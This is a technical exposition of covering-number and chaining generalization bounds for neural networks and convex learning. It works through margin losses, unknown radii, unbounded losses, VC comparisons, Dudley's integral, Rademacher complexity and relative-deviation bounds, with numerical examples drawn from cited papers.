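The last row is worse than the 22.2 per parameter that comes from counting every setting a computer can represent when it stores each parameter in 32 bits. K is so large here that two settings count as near-copies in the proof only if they agree to more digits than the computer stores, although trained networks often tolerate much coarser rounding. Each further layer of width 1,000 makes this worse by adding about 6.9 per parameter. At 100 layers, log K is 695.

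*Generalization Bounds and Statistical Guarantees for Multi-Task and Multiple Operator Learning* (Weihs and Schaeffer, 2026) applies a covering bound of this type to networks that learn operators, which turn one function into another, such as the starting condition of a differential equation into its solution. The networks combine ReLU subnetworks with limits on depth, width, weight size and the number of non-zero weights. These subnetworks have to grow extremely fast as the target error shrinks, and the resulting error bound shrinks very slowly with n, the number of operators sampled. The bound is proportional to (log log n / log log log n)^(−2/s), where s is the dimension of the domain of the functions that describe the operators. Even with s = 1, going from a billion operators to a billion billion reduces this expression by only about 7%.

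### Replacing the zero-one loss

A Lipschitz bound on a network's output gives a Lipschitz bound on its loss only if the loss changes gradually with the output. The zero-one loss instead jumps between 0 and 1. Suppose the labels are y = +1 and y = −1, and the network predicts the sign of its score f(x). A positive example with a score of 0.0001 has a loss of 0. A tiny change to the parameters can change the score to −0.0001 and the loss to 1, so the loss has no finite Lipschitz constant K.

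Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022), in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*, show how badly a cover can fail when a hard threshold is applied. Their first set contains every function that moves a number by at most r/2. The identity function is within r/2 of all of them, so it covers the set by itself. Their second set contains the threshold functions, which output 1 for numbers at or above some cut-off and 0 for numbers below it. On m points, thresholds can produce only m + 1 different output patterns.

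Now suppose we apply a function from the first set and then a threshold to m different points between 0 and r/2. For any subset of these points, the first set contains a function that raises the points in the subset by r/2 and lowers the others by r/2. A threshold at r/4 then outputs 1 for exactly the points in the subset. All 2ᵐ output patterns are therefore possible, and any two of them differ by 1 on at least one point, so a cover at any radius below 1/2 needs at least 2ᵐ functions. For 20 points that is more than a million, although one function covers the first set and 21 cover the thresholds.

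The usual solution is to replace the jump with a slope. The ramp loss, a kind of margin loss, depends on a chosen margin γ > 0:

- it is 1 if y·f(x) ≤ 0, when the prediction is wrong or undecided
- it is 1 − y·f(x)/γ if y·f(x) is between 0 and γ
- it is 0 if y·f(x) ≥ γ

The ramp loss changes by at most 1/γ per unit change in the score, so λ = 1/γ. It always lies between 0 and 1, as Hoeffding's inequality requires here, and is never lower than the zero-one loss. Any upper bound on the population ramp loss is therefore also an upper bound on the true error rate. Long and Sedghi use the margin loss in this way.

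The drawback is a higher empirical loss. With γ = 0.1, a correct prediction with a score of 0.03 has a loss of 0.7, although its zero-one loss is 0. A smaller margin reduces this penalty but increases K. A bound that depends on log K grows only modestly, since reducing γ from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.3 per parameter.

The margin is meaningful only if the weights are limited. Multiplying the weights and bias of a network's last layer by ten multiplies every score by ten without changing any prediction. Without a limit, any network that classifies all its training examples correctly could reach any margin by scaling up that layer.

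With both limits in place, uniform convergence holds even for the one-parameter sin(wx) classifiers, for which it can otherwise fail at every sample size. Suppose that w lies between −10 and 10, that x lies between −1 and 1, and that γ = 0.1. The score sin(wx) changes by at most 1 per unit of change in w, so K = 10, and 10,000 values of w are enough to approximate every ramp loss to within 0.01. The limit on x is essential, because K would be 10 billion if x could be as large as a billion.

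### Two small sets with no finite cover

A network can lack a small cover even when each of its layers has one. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani show this with two sets of functions. The first contains the functions wx of an input x, where w and x are both strictly between 0 and 1. At radius 0.01, 50 values of w cover it. The second contains only the function 1/y, so one point covers it. Applying 1/y to the output of wx gives the functions 1/(wx), and this set has no finite cover at any radius.

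Any finite list of values of w has a smallest member w*, and we can choose a new w small enough that 1/w is greater than 1/w* + r. Since every x is below 1, dividing by x widens the gap, so 1/(wx) exceeds 1/(w*x) by more than r at every input. The other functions on the list are smaller than 1/(w*x). The new function is therefore more than r away from every function on the list, so no finite list can be a cover.

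The step from parameters to losses fails here because 1/y becomes arbitrarily steep near zero. The values w = 0.01 and w = 0.005 differ by only 0.005, but the corresponding functions differ by more than 100 at every input. If w and x were kept at or above 0.1, K would be at most 1,000 and the step would work. Real networks contain similar divisions. For example, a normalisation layer divides its inputs by their standard deviation, which can be close to zero. Implementations usually add a small constant to the variance first. A constant of 0.00001 limits the magnification to a factor of about 316 per layer.

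Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani propose adding random noise between the two functions instead of requiring the second to be Lipschitz. Suppose two intermediate values differ by t, and each receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The probability of any event then differs by at most t/(2σ) between the two noisy values. Applying another function afterwards cannot increase this difference, even if the function is a hard threshold. If the function's outputs lie between 0 and 1, its average output changes by at most t/(2σ), so 1/(2σ) replaces the Lipschitz constant. The noise can be tiny because the metric entropy depends only logarithmically on σ. For networks trained on images of handwritten digits, they computed bounds with σ as small as about 10⁻²⁴⁰. Their analysis requires activation functions with bounded outputs, which excludes the ReLU.

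## The union bound over the grid and the sample size it gives

The count of grid points and the Lipschitz constant are all that the covering argument needs for its main theorem. Suppose that the n examples come independently from one distribution and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. The parameters lie in a ball of radius R in d dimensions, where the loss on any example changes by at most K per unit of distance. Fix a cover radius r, no larger than R, before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting θ in the ball then satisfies

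|L(θ) − L̂(θ)| ≤ 2Kr + √( (d·log(3R/r) + log(2/δ)) / (2n) )

The theorem is standard teaching material. *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers* (Kakade) and *Uniform bounds of generalization gap* (Wu, 2023) give versions for any set of functions with a finite cover. *PAC Learning; Infinite H* (Sutherland, 2023) works through the case of logistic regression.

### The proof

By the volume bound, the ball has a cover at radius r made up of at most (3R/r)ᵈ of its points. The cover depends on d, R and r but not on the examples.

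Each grid point is therefore a model fixed in advance, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply as they do to any finite list, with (3R/r)ᵈ in the role of M. For any t > 0,

P( some grid point has a gap larger than t ) ≤ 2·(3R/r)ᵈ·exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the square root in the theorem. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every grid point has a gap of at most t.

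Now suppose that the sample is one for which this holds. Take any θ in the ball, and let θ′ be a grid point within r of it. Adding and subtracting the two losses of θ′ gives

L(θ) − L̂(θ) = [L(θ) − L(θ′)] + [L(θ′) − L̂(θ′)] + [L̂(θ′) − L̂(θ)]

The losses of θ and θ′ differ by at most Kr on every example, so their averages also differ by at most Kr, both over fresh examples (the first bracket) and over the training examples (the last). The middle bracket is the gap at a grid point, which is at most t in absolute value. The total is at most 2Kr + t, which proves the theorem.

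Once the sample is good for the finitely many grid points, this last step extends the result to infinitely many settings by arithmetic alone, so it adds nothing to the failure probability.

### Solving for the number of examples

To guarantee a gap of at most ε, we can allow ε/2 for each of the two terms. Setting r = ε/(4K) makes 2Kr equal to ε/2, and the square root is at most ε/2 when

n ≥ (2/ε²) · ( d·log(12RK/ε) + log(2/δ) )

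Suppose there are ten parameters, with R = K = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A linear model with ten inputs fits this description if its input vectors have length at most 1 and its loss is the absolute error capped at 1. The cover radius is 0.025, and the grid has at most 120¹⁰ points, or about 6 × 10²⁰. The natural logarithm of that number is 47.9, and log(2/δ) adds 3.7. Multiplying the sum by 2/ε² = 200 gives 10,313 examples. The next table changes one quantity at a time.

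| Change from the basic case | Examples sufficient |
|---|---|
| None (d = 10, R = K = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05) | 10,313 |
| Radius R = 10 | 14,918 |
| Target gap ε = 0.05 | 46,797 |
| Failure probability δ = one in a million | 12,477 |
| d = 20 | 19,888 |
| d = 1,000 | 958,237 |

R and K appear only as a product inside the logarithm, so a tenfold increase in either adds about 4,600 examples. Halving ε quadruples the factor in front and also requires a finer grid, so the sample size rises by slightly more than a factor of four. Making the failure probability very small adds few examples. The number of parameters, d, matters most because the sample size grows almost in proportion to it.

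### A finer grid costs little

The equal split between the two terms makes the algebra easy, but it wastes examples. A one-page course handout, *Generalization bounds using covering number* (2019), uses the same number for the cover radius and for the accuracy at the grid points. When K = 1 this amounts to r = ε/3, which takes more than twice as many examples as the equal split. Here is the basic case with other choices of r:

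| Cover radius r | Grid points, at most | Examples sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.033 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 21,910 |
| 0.025 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 10,313 |
| 0.005 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 4,177 |
| 0.0005 | 6 × 10³⁷ | 4,627 |
| 0.000001 | 6 × 10⁶⁴ | 7,642 |

The best value is about r = 0.0033, which needs 4,116 examples, or 40% of the number from the equal split. At that value, 2Kr is only about a fifteenth of the permitted gap. Reducing r shrinks 2Kr proportionally but adds to the sample size only through a logarithm. Even the very fine grid in the last row needs fewer examples than the equal split.

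When n is given and we want the smallest bound on the gap, Sutherland's choice of r = R/√n is convenient. It makes the first term 2KR/√n, which is no larger in order than the second term, so shrinking r faster would not improve the rate. With 10,313 examples in the basic case, this choice lowers the bound from 0.1 to 0.074. The bound shrinks like √(d·log n / n) as n grows, and arguments that use several grids at once can remove the log n factor.

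### What has to be fixed before the data arrive

Hoeffding's inequality requires that the grid points do not depend on the sample, so its guarantee for a single model applies only to a model fixed in advance. Suppose we train a model on 10,313 examples and then make it the only grid point. This grid covers the trained model exactly, with r = 0, and the formula would give a gap of at most 0.013. Using that bound would be like judging the luckiest of a thousand guessers as if nobody had selected them, because it ignores that we used the sample to select the model.

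For the same reason, the centre of the ball, its radius and the cover radius must not depend on the sample. Kakade's version of the theorem uses the best r, which is allowed because we can calculate it from n, d, R, K and δ alone. The centre can be randomly drawn initial weights, or weights from earlier training that used none of the n examples.

The trained model and the choice of its nearest grid point can depend on the data in any way. The theorem assumes nothing about the training algorithm except that its output lies in the ball.

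### A radius nobody knows in advance

If we measure the length of the parameter vector after training and find that it is 7, we cannot then apply the theorem with R = 7, because that choice of R came from the data.

Long and Sedghi handle this with a second union bound, over balls of radius 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. We allow the j-th ball a failure probability of δ/(2j²). (Their appendix prints 1/(2j²), without the factor δ that the argument needs.) These probabilities sum to about 0.82δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the theorem holds on all the balls at once. After training, we may then use the smallest ball that contains the model.

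For a parameter vector of length 7, we use the fourth ball, which has R = 8. The term log(2/δ) rises from 3.7 to 7.2, and with the other quantities as in the basic case, a gap of 0.1 requires 15,165 examples. If we had known before training that R = 7 would hold, 14,205 would have been enough, so not knowing the radius in advance requires about 7% more examples.

Doubling the radii loosens the bound more when K grows quickly with the radius. For Long and Sedghi's convolutional networks, log K grows in proportion to β, the distance from the initial weights. Rounding β up to the next radius in the sequence can nearly double it, and their final bound contains 2β where the bound for a known radius has β. Evenly spaced radii 1, 2, 3, … would avoid most of this loss, because rounding up would add at most 1 to β and the position j in the sequence would still enter only through 2·log j.

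### From a small gap to a good model

As with a finite list, gaps of at most ε put the model with the lowest empirical loss within 2ε of the best. A decomposition in Sutherland (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, nearly halves this. Let θ̂ be the minimiser of the empirical loss and θ* the minimiser of the population loss. Since L̂(θ̂) ≤ L̂(θ*),

L(θ̂) − L(θ*) ≤ [L(θ̂) − L̂(θ̂)] + [L̂(θ*) − L(θ*)]

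The first bracket needs the theorem because θ̂ depends on the data. Hoeffding's inequality for a single model is enough for the second, because θ*, though unknown, depends only on the distribution and not on the sample. In the basic case with 10,313 examples, the first bracket is at most 0.1 and the second at most 0.013. Both bounds hold together with probability at least 95%, because each bracket needs a bound in only one direction. The trained model is therefore within 0.113 of the best in the ball, instead of within 0.2.

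Training a neural network rarely finds the exact minimiser of the empirical loss. If training stops at a loss above the minimum, the right-hand side of the bound increases by the difference.

### Unbounded losses

The proof uses the bound on the loss only in Hoeffding's inequality. If the loss on each example lies in an interval of length b instead of 1, the square-root term is multiplied by b, and the number of examples needed for a given ε is multiplied by about b².

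The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), grows without limit as wrong predictions become more confident, but Sutherland points out that it is bounded on a ball. If the parameter vector has length at most R and the inputs have length at most C, a linear model's score lies between −RC and RC, and the loss varies by exactly RC over that interval. With R = C = 1, the width of the range and K are both 1, so the basic figure of 10,313 examples also applies to logistic regression. With R = 10, the figure is about 1.49 million, a hundred times the 14,918 in the table. When a loss has no cap, the radius therefore affects the sample size far more than the logarithm suggests.

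When losses are unbounded, the empirical and population losses can be very far apart even though the comparison between models is unaffected. This can happen if one example in a million adds the same huge constant to every model's loss. Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables*, avoid this by subtracting from each loss its value at the centre of the ball. The Lipschitz condition keeps the difference between −KR and KR, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again.

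Sutherland notes that the losses need not be bounded if they are sub-Gaussian, which means large deviations from the mean are at most about as likely as under a normal distribution. Some such condition is necessary when the parameters are also unbounded. Cheng and colleagues prove this with a single parameter θ and the loss (θ − z)²/2, which is smallest on average when θ is the mean of z. Suppose z is 0 with probability 0.9999 and 20,000 otherwise, so its mean is 2. A sample of 1,000 examples consists entirely of zeros about 90% of the time. A learner that outputs 0 on such a sample has a population loss 2 higher than the best possible. A learner that outputs anything else fails on another distribution of the same type. The same argument works for larger samples if the nonzero value of z is made rarer and larger.

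### Losses that change too fast

Bounding the loss does not remove the need for a Lipschitz condition. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) shows this with a construction in two parameters. In it, m points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and each example selects each point independently with probability 1/2. The loss on an example is 1 at the points it selects, falls steeply to 0 within a thin sliver of the disc around each of them, and is 0 elsewhere. With 20 examples and 4 million points, there is a 98% chance that at least one point is selected by none of the examples. A training procedure that returns such a point has an empirical loss of 0 and a population loss of 1/2. The same can happen with any larger sample if m is large enough.

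The covering bound is vacuous here, as it should be, because the log K term reflects a real danger in this construction. The slivers have to be so thin that K is m²/2, or about 8 trillion for 4 million points. Since m must grow like 2ⁿ for n examples to be too few, log K grows in proportion to n, and the bound does not shrink as n increases.

### Dependent data

The argument uses the independence of the examples only in Hoeffding's inequality. If the examples depend on one another, the grid and the Lipschitz step stay the same, but we must replace Hoeffding's inequality at each grid point with one that allows dependence.

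The simplest case is data that come in groups, such as frames from separate video clips. If the clips are independent and each contributes the same number of frames, the average losses on the clips are independent and lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them with the number of clips in place of n. A set of 10,313 frames from 100 clips then counts as 100 examples, because in the worst case all the frames of a clip are identical. For a time series in which the dependence fades, a similar argument applies after dividing the series into blocks, and the effective number of examples depends on how quickly the dependence fades.

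### Comparison with VC dimension

An older argument for uniform convergence of classifiers needs no limit on the weights and no margin. It uses the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points on which a set of classifiers can produce every possible pattern of labels. If the VC dimension is finite, on the order of (VC dimension + log(1/δ))/ε² examples ensure uniform convergence of the error rate. The proof counts label patterns on finite samples instead of parameter settings, so it works even though the zero-one loss is discontinuous.

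In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) prove that a ReLU network with d parameters and D layers has a VC dimension of at most order d·D·log d. They also construct networks whose VC dimension is at least of order d·D·log(d/D). The weights of these networks store labels in their binary digits. The first layer uses the input to select one weight, and the later layers extract the digit that the input specifies, so a weight with m digits can hold m labels.

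Limiting the weights improves little on the VC-dimension bound. For networks of width w with weights between −1 and 1, log K is roughly D·log w, so the logarithm of the grid's size is of order d·D·log w. The VC dimension grows at the same rate unless the network is extremely deep and narrow. For the network with four hidden layers of 1,000 units and about 4 million parameters, the explicit formula of Bartlett and colleagues gives a VC dimension of at most 290 million. The logarithm of the rounding grid's size was 167 million for an output error of 0.01. The two numbers are not exactly comparable because the constants in the sample-size bounds differ, but both bounds require hundreds of millions of examples or more.

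Each method also applies to some cases where the other does not. The one-parameter sin(wx) classifiers have infinite VC dimension, so the VC bound gives no guarantee for them. With w between −10 and 10, x between −1 and 1 and a margin of 0.1, the covering theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 in their ramp loss from 2,617 examples. The VC bound applies to ReLU classifiers with arbitrarily large weights, for which no finite K exists.

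### Lower bounds of order d/ε²

Apart from its logarithm, the covering bound grows like d/ε², and no proof can improve on this for uniform convergence in general. Feldman shows that uniform convergence requires this growth even if every loss is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

The unit ball in d dimensions contains at least e^(d/8) unit vectors that are pairwise at least 60 degrees apart. Each example consists of an independent fair coin toss for each of these vectors. The loss at θ is the larger of 1/2 and the largest inner product between θ and a vector whose coin landed heads. If θ is itself one of the vectors, its loss is 1 after heads and 1/2 after tails, regardless of the other coins, so the losses at these vectors are independent. With n examples and M such vectors, the largest gap between average loss on the sample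 and expected loss grows like √(log M / n). Since M is at least e^(d/8), keeping this gap below ε takes a number of examples of order d/ε².

By a normal approximation, this construction requires about d/(64ε²) examples, which is 1,600 for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. The theorem requires 958,237 with the equal split and about 391,000 with the best r. The upper and lower bounds grow in the same way, but they differ by a factor of about 250 even with the best r.

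Learning can also succeed without uniform convergence. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove that for bounded, convex, Lipschitz losses the minimiser of the empirical loss needs only about d/ε + 1/ε² examples, up to a logarithm. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 110,000 instead of 10 million, ignoring constants. Other methods, such as stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters using one example at a time, need about 1/ε² examples whatever the dimension, but the number the minimiser needs can grow with d. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, construct a convex problem with d = 6n in which the minimiser is unique and, with probability at least 1/2, its population loss exceeds the best possible by a constant.

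The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, and without convexity these savings disappear in the worst case. Cheng and colleagues prove that for general losses with K = 1 and no cap, every learning method needs on the order of (R²/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)) examples, and that minimising the empirical loss achieves this. For the lower bound, they pack exponentially many points into the ball and surround each with a small dip in the loss. Each example switches the dips on or off at random, and one dip, unknown to the learner, is on slightly more often than the rest. The learner has to identify it among exponentially many candidates, which takes this many examples however it uses the data. Real networks may have much more benign losses, but a proof that fewer examples are enough has to use some property of those losses beyond d, R and K.

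These results describe the regime where n is much larger than d. For large d, with R = K = 1 and the best choice of r, the theorem's bound on the gap falls below 1 at about 2.5 examples per parameter and reaches 0.1 at about 390 examples per parameter.

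## Using several grids at once, and faster rates when the training loss is small

The covering bound on the gap shrinks like √(d·log n / n). For a ball of parameters, the factor log n comes from the union bound, which counts the same misleading samples once for every near-copy of a model. Suppose K = 1 and two grid points are 0.002 apart, so their losses differ by at most 0.002 on any example. With 10,313 examples, the gap at either point can have a standard deviation of about 0.005, but the difference between the two gaps has a standard deviation of at most 0.00002. Chaining avoids most of the repeated counting by using successively finer grids and applying the union bound only to the differences between one grid and the next.

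### A chain of grids

Take grids with radii R, R/2, R/4 and so on, all made of points in the ball. Grid 0 is the centre alone. Every point of grid j has a parent, the nearest point of grid j − 1, which is at most R/2^(j−1) away. For any setting θ, we pick the nearest point θₘ in a very fine grid m and follow the parents back to the centre θ₀. Writing Δ(θ) for the generalisation gap L(θ) − L̂(θ), we have

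Δ(θ) = Δ(θ₀) + [Δ(θ₁) − Δ(θ₀)] + … + [Δ(θₘ) − Δ(θₘ₋₁)] + [Δ(θ) − Δ(θₘ)]

The first term is the gap of a single model fixed in advance, so its average is zero. The last term is at most 2KR/2ᵐ and goes to zero as m grows.

The brackets in between need a union bound, but a cheap one. At level j there is one bracket for each point of grid j, so there are at most (1 + 2^(j+1))ᵈ of them. In each, the two losses differ by at most KR/2^(j−1) on every example. Hoeffding's inequality implies that if M averages of n independent numbers all have mean zero, and the numbers lie between −b and b, then the largest average is at most b·√(2·log M / n) in expectation. Level j therefore contributes at most

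(KR/2^(j−1)) · √(2d·log(1 + 2^(j+1)) / n)

From one level to the next, the first factor halves while the square root grows only slowly. The contributions are 1.79, 1.05, 0.60, 0.33 and so on, in units of KR·√(d/n), and they add up to about 4.2. Hence

expected largest gap ≤ 4.2 · KR · √(d/n)

The bound no longer has the log n factor, so it has the same order in d and n as Feldman's lower bound for uniform convergence. Sarkar works through the same example in *Uniform Law of Large Numbers* and finds the same improvement.

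We can turn this into a high-probability guarantee because replacing one training example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n. The bounded differences inequality, a generalisation of Hoeffding's, then implies that the largest gap exceeds its expected value by more than √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. Chen and Shin (2022), in *Random Processes*, take this step for a set of Lipschitz functions.

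Chaining improves the numerical bound little, because the factor it removes, √(log n), is not very large for any realistic n. In the basic case of the previous section (d = 10, R = K = 1, δ = 0.05) with 10,313 examples, the chained bound is 0.14, while a single grid with the best radius gives 0.065. If we instead apply the ordinary union bound to all the points of the grid with radius R/32 and chain only over the finer grids, the constant falls from 4.2 to 1.65 and the bound falls to 0.063. With a million examples, this chain gives 0.0065 and the single grid gives 0.0075.

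### Dudley's entropy integral

Each term of the sum is a radius multiplied by the square root of the metric entropy at a nearby radius. Since the radii halve, the sum is, up to a constant, the area under the curve √(log N(r)). This area is Dudley's entropy integral, named after the mathematician R. M. Dudley:

expected largest gap ≤ (C/√n) · ∫ √(log N(r)) dr

Here N(r) is the number of loss functions needed for a cover at radius r, so it already includes K, and C is a constant. The integral runs from zero to the largest distance between two loss functions. If it diverges near zero, the chain can stop at some radius α, and a term for the remaining distance is added directly to the bound, as with a single grid. Kakade's *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers* gives a version of this kind in which that term is 4α.

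Chaining matters much more for sets that can't be described by finitely many parameters, whose metric entropy grows like a power r^(−p) instead of a logarithm. *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* compares the two methods. A single grid gives a bound of order n^(−1/(p+2)), while chaining gives n^(−1/2) if p is below 2 and n^(−1/p) if p is above 2. For instance, the 1-Lipschitz functions on [0, 1] have p = 1. With a million examples, and ignoring constants, a single grid gives a bound of 0.01 for this set and chaining gives 0.001.

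The integral can be too large by more than a constant factor. If we replace the gaps by jointly normal random variables, Sudakov's inequality gives a lower bound on their expected maximum, which Chen and Shin picture as the largest rectangle that fits under the curve. Chen and Wang show that for the Euclidean ball, the integral and the rectangle's area are both of order √d, so the integral is correct up to a constant. For the ℓ1 ball, the integral is too large by a factor of order log d. A refinement called generic chaining always gives the right order for normal variables, but it is harder to calculate.

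### Covers measured on the training examples

So far, two models have counted as close only if their losses are close on every possible example. A weaker condition is enough, and the proof goes through a quantity called Rademacher complexity. Give each training example a random sign sᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a set of models is

the average, over the random signs, of the maximum over θ of (s₁·ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + sₙ·ℓ(θ, zₙ)) / n

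The Rademacher complexity measures how well the losses of some model in the set can match random signs. It is zero for a set containing a single model. For classifiers that can produce every pattern of labels on the sample, such as the sin(wx) classifiers on suitable points, it is 1/2 under the zero-one loss, because some classifier is wrong on exactly the examples with positive signs, and on average half the signs are positive.

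The expected largest gap is at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity. The proof uses a second, independent sample of n examples. A model's population loss is its expected average loss on this second sample, so the expected largest gap is at most the expected largest difference between the average losses on the two samples. Exchanging the i-th examples of the two samples flips the sign of the i-th difference in loss but does not change the samples' joint distribution, so multiplying each of the n differences by an independent random sign leaves the expectation unchanged. Separating the two samples then bounds this expectation by the sum of two terms, each equal to the expected Rademacher complexity.

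Once we fix the sample, only the signs are random. Because the signs are independent of the training examples, chaining can use grids that depend on those examples, which the single-grid argument does not allow. The distance between two models becomes the root-mean-square difference between their losses on the n training examples, so their behavior on other inputs does not matter.

Measuring distance on the sample gives bounds for some sets that have no Lipschitz constant. Threshold functions, which jump from 0 to 1 at a cut-off, are an example. Two thresholds with different cut-offs disagree on some input, so no finite set of thresholds covers them all if distance is the largest difference over all possible inputs. But two thresholds that disagree on 1% of the sample are at root-mean-square distance 0.1 on it. A hundred well-placed thresholds therefore cover the whole set at radius 0.1,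 whatever the sample size, and about 1/r² do so at radius r. The entropy integral is then finite, and the gap is of order 1/√n. Counting the n + 1 patterns that thresholds can produce on n points gives the weaker bound √(log n / n). Sarkar removes the same √(log n) factor for any set of classifiers with finite VC dimension.

The general theorem has large constants. *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* proves it with a factor of 12 in front of the integral, and converting Rademacher complexity to a bound on the gap doubles that factor. For the ball with KR = 1, the resulting bound is about 34·√(d/n). In the basic case with 10,313 examples, this bound is 1.06, which is vacuous, whereas a single grid gives 0.065.

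### Keeping the logarithm of K

A more serious defect of the chained bound 4.2·KR·√(d/n) is that it is proportional to K, while the single-grid bound depends on K only through log K. Long and Sedghi warn that using Dudley's integral "in the standard way" makes the dependence on the Lipschitz constant exponentially worse. For the five-layer network of width 1,000 with weights between −1 and 1, K is about 5 × 10¹⁵, whereas √(log 3K) is about 6. The number of examples needed grows with the square of these factors. Ignoring constants, the single-grid bound requires about 37 examples per parameter, and the chained bound requires more than 10³¹.

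Long and Sedghi avoid the problem with a result from Giné and Guillou (2001), in *On consistency of kernel density estimators for randomly censored data*. If at most (B/r)ᵈ functions cover the set of losses at every radius r, with B at least 5, then for large enough n, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

L(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + C·√( (d·log B + log(1/δ)) / n )

For a ball of parameters, B = 3KR, so this bound has neither the log n factor of the single grid nor the factor K of the standard chain.

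An elementary change to the chain also brings the logarithm back. The standard calculation starts at the centre of the ball and allows for losses that differ by as much as KR. But the losses lie between 0 and 1, so no two of them can differ by more than 1. *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* accordingly stops the integral at the largest root-mean-square loss on the sample. Stopping at 1 gives

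∫₀¹ √(d·log(3KR/r)) dr ≤ √( d·(1 + log(3KR)) )

We start the chain at a grid of radius about 1/K, apply the ordinary union bound there, and use chaining only for finer grids. The exponential penalty therefore comes from where the chain starts, not from chaining itself. If KR is well below 1, the bound proportional to K is the better of the two, because all the models in the ball have nearly the same loss. Long and Sedghi keep a version of this bound for networks whose weights have stayed close to their initial values.

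The result of Giné and Guillou also takes account of the variance of the losses. Aistleitner (2015), in *Fully explicit large deviation inequalities for empirical processes*, quotes a version with explicit constants. If the loss of every model has variance at most v, the expected largest gap is at most

30·√(2dv·log(5B/√v) / n) + 7,200·d·log(5B/√v) / n

In the basic case, where v is at most 1/4 and B is 6 after subtracting each loss's mean, this bound takes about 6.4 million examples to fall to 0.1, some 600 times as many as the simplest single-grid bound. The formula is useful because, when v is tiny, its first term nearly disappears and the rest falls like 1/n.

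### Faster rates when the training loss is small

A loss between 0 and 1 with mean L(θ) has variance at most L(θ), so the empirical loss fluctuates little when L(θ) is small.

The faster rate is easiest to see with a finite list of M models and a training loss of exactly zero. A model with population loss above ε has a non-zero loss on more than a fraction ε of fresh examples. The chance that it has zero loss on all n training examples is therefore at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−nε). By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model with zero training loss has a population loss of at most (log M + log(1/δ))/n. For 1,000 models and 1,000 examples, this bound is 0.0099, compared with 0.073 from the general finite-class bound.

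For other values of the training loss, the right tool is a relative of Hoeffding's inequality that becomes stronger as the mean gets smaller:

P( L̂(θ) ≤ L(θ) − t ) ≤ exp(−nt² / (2L(θ)))

Writing a for (log M + log(1/δ))/n, applying the union bound and solving for L(θ), we get, for all M models at once,

L(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + √(2a·L̂(θ)) + 2a

These are called relative-deviation bounds because they measure the gap relative to the square root of the loss. The term with √a dominates when the training loss is large, and the term with a dominates when the loss is near zero.

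To extend the bound to a ball of parameters, a single grid is enough. With r = 1/(Kn), moving to the nearest grid point changes each loss by at most 1/n, and log M is at most d·log(3KRn). For any η > 0, √(2a·L̂(θ)) is at most η·L̂(θ) + a/(2η), which leads to the form that Long and Sedghi use:

L(θ) ≤ (1 + η)·L̂(θ) + C·( d·log(KRn) + log(1/δ) ) / n

The constant C depends on η. The next table gives the bound on the gap in the basic case, calculated from the version with explicit constants.

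| Training loss | Gap at most, n = 10,313 | Gap at most, n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.0021 |
| 0.1 | 0.066 | 0.0058 |
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.0099 |
| Any (single grid, Hoeffding) | 0.065 | 0.0075 |

At zero training loss, a hundred times as much data shrinks the bound by a factor of about 70, whereas the ordinary bound shrinks by a factor of 9. Large networks often reach a training loss near zero, so this seems to be the relevant case for them. But the bound is still useful only when n is larger than d·log(KRn). For the five-layer network with about 4 million parameters, it stays above 1 until there are about 460 million examples, even with a perfect fit to the training data.

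Vladimir Vapnik gave the first relative-deviation bounds for classifiers, counting label patterns instead of grid points. Proofs of such bounds relied on the lemma that, if a coin lands heads with probability p above 1/m, the number of heads in m tosses is at least its mean with probability greater than 1/4. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, report that they knew of no proof of the lemma in the machine-learning literature until two of them supplied one that year. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) proves a general relative-deviation bound for margin losses using covering numbers, and reports that Peter Bartlett stated a special case in 1998 without a proof.

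Rademacher complexity can also give rates of order 1/n when the calculation is restricted to models with small loss, a technique called localisation. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023), which bounds the chance that a design fails in a new situation, uses covering numbers and relative deviations instead, partly because the constants in localised bounds make them questionable below about ten million examples.

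### Regression with a network sized to the data

All these fast rates require a small loss, which is impossible when the data are noisy. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) therefore calls them "optimistic" and reserves "fast" for cases where the excess over the best possible loss falls like 1/n even if the best loss is large. Regression with squared error is one such case. Suppose that each label is y = g(x) + noise, where g is the unknown target function with values between −1 and 1, and the noise is normal with mean zero and variance σ². For a model f with outputs in the same range, consider the excess loss (f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)². Its mean is the average of (f(x) − g(x))², and its variance is at most 4(1 + σ²) times that mean. For any fixed σ², the variance of the excess loss therefore shrinks to zero as f approaches g, even though the labels remain noisy.

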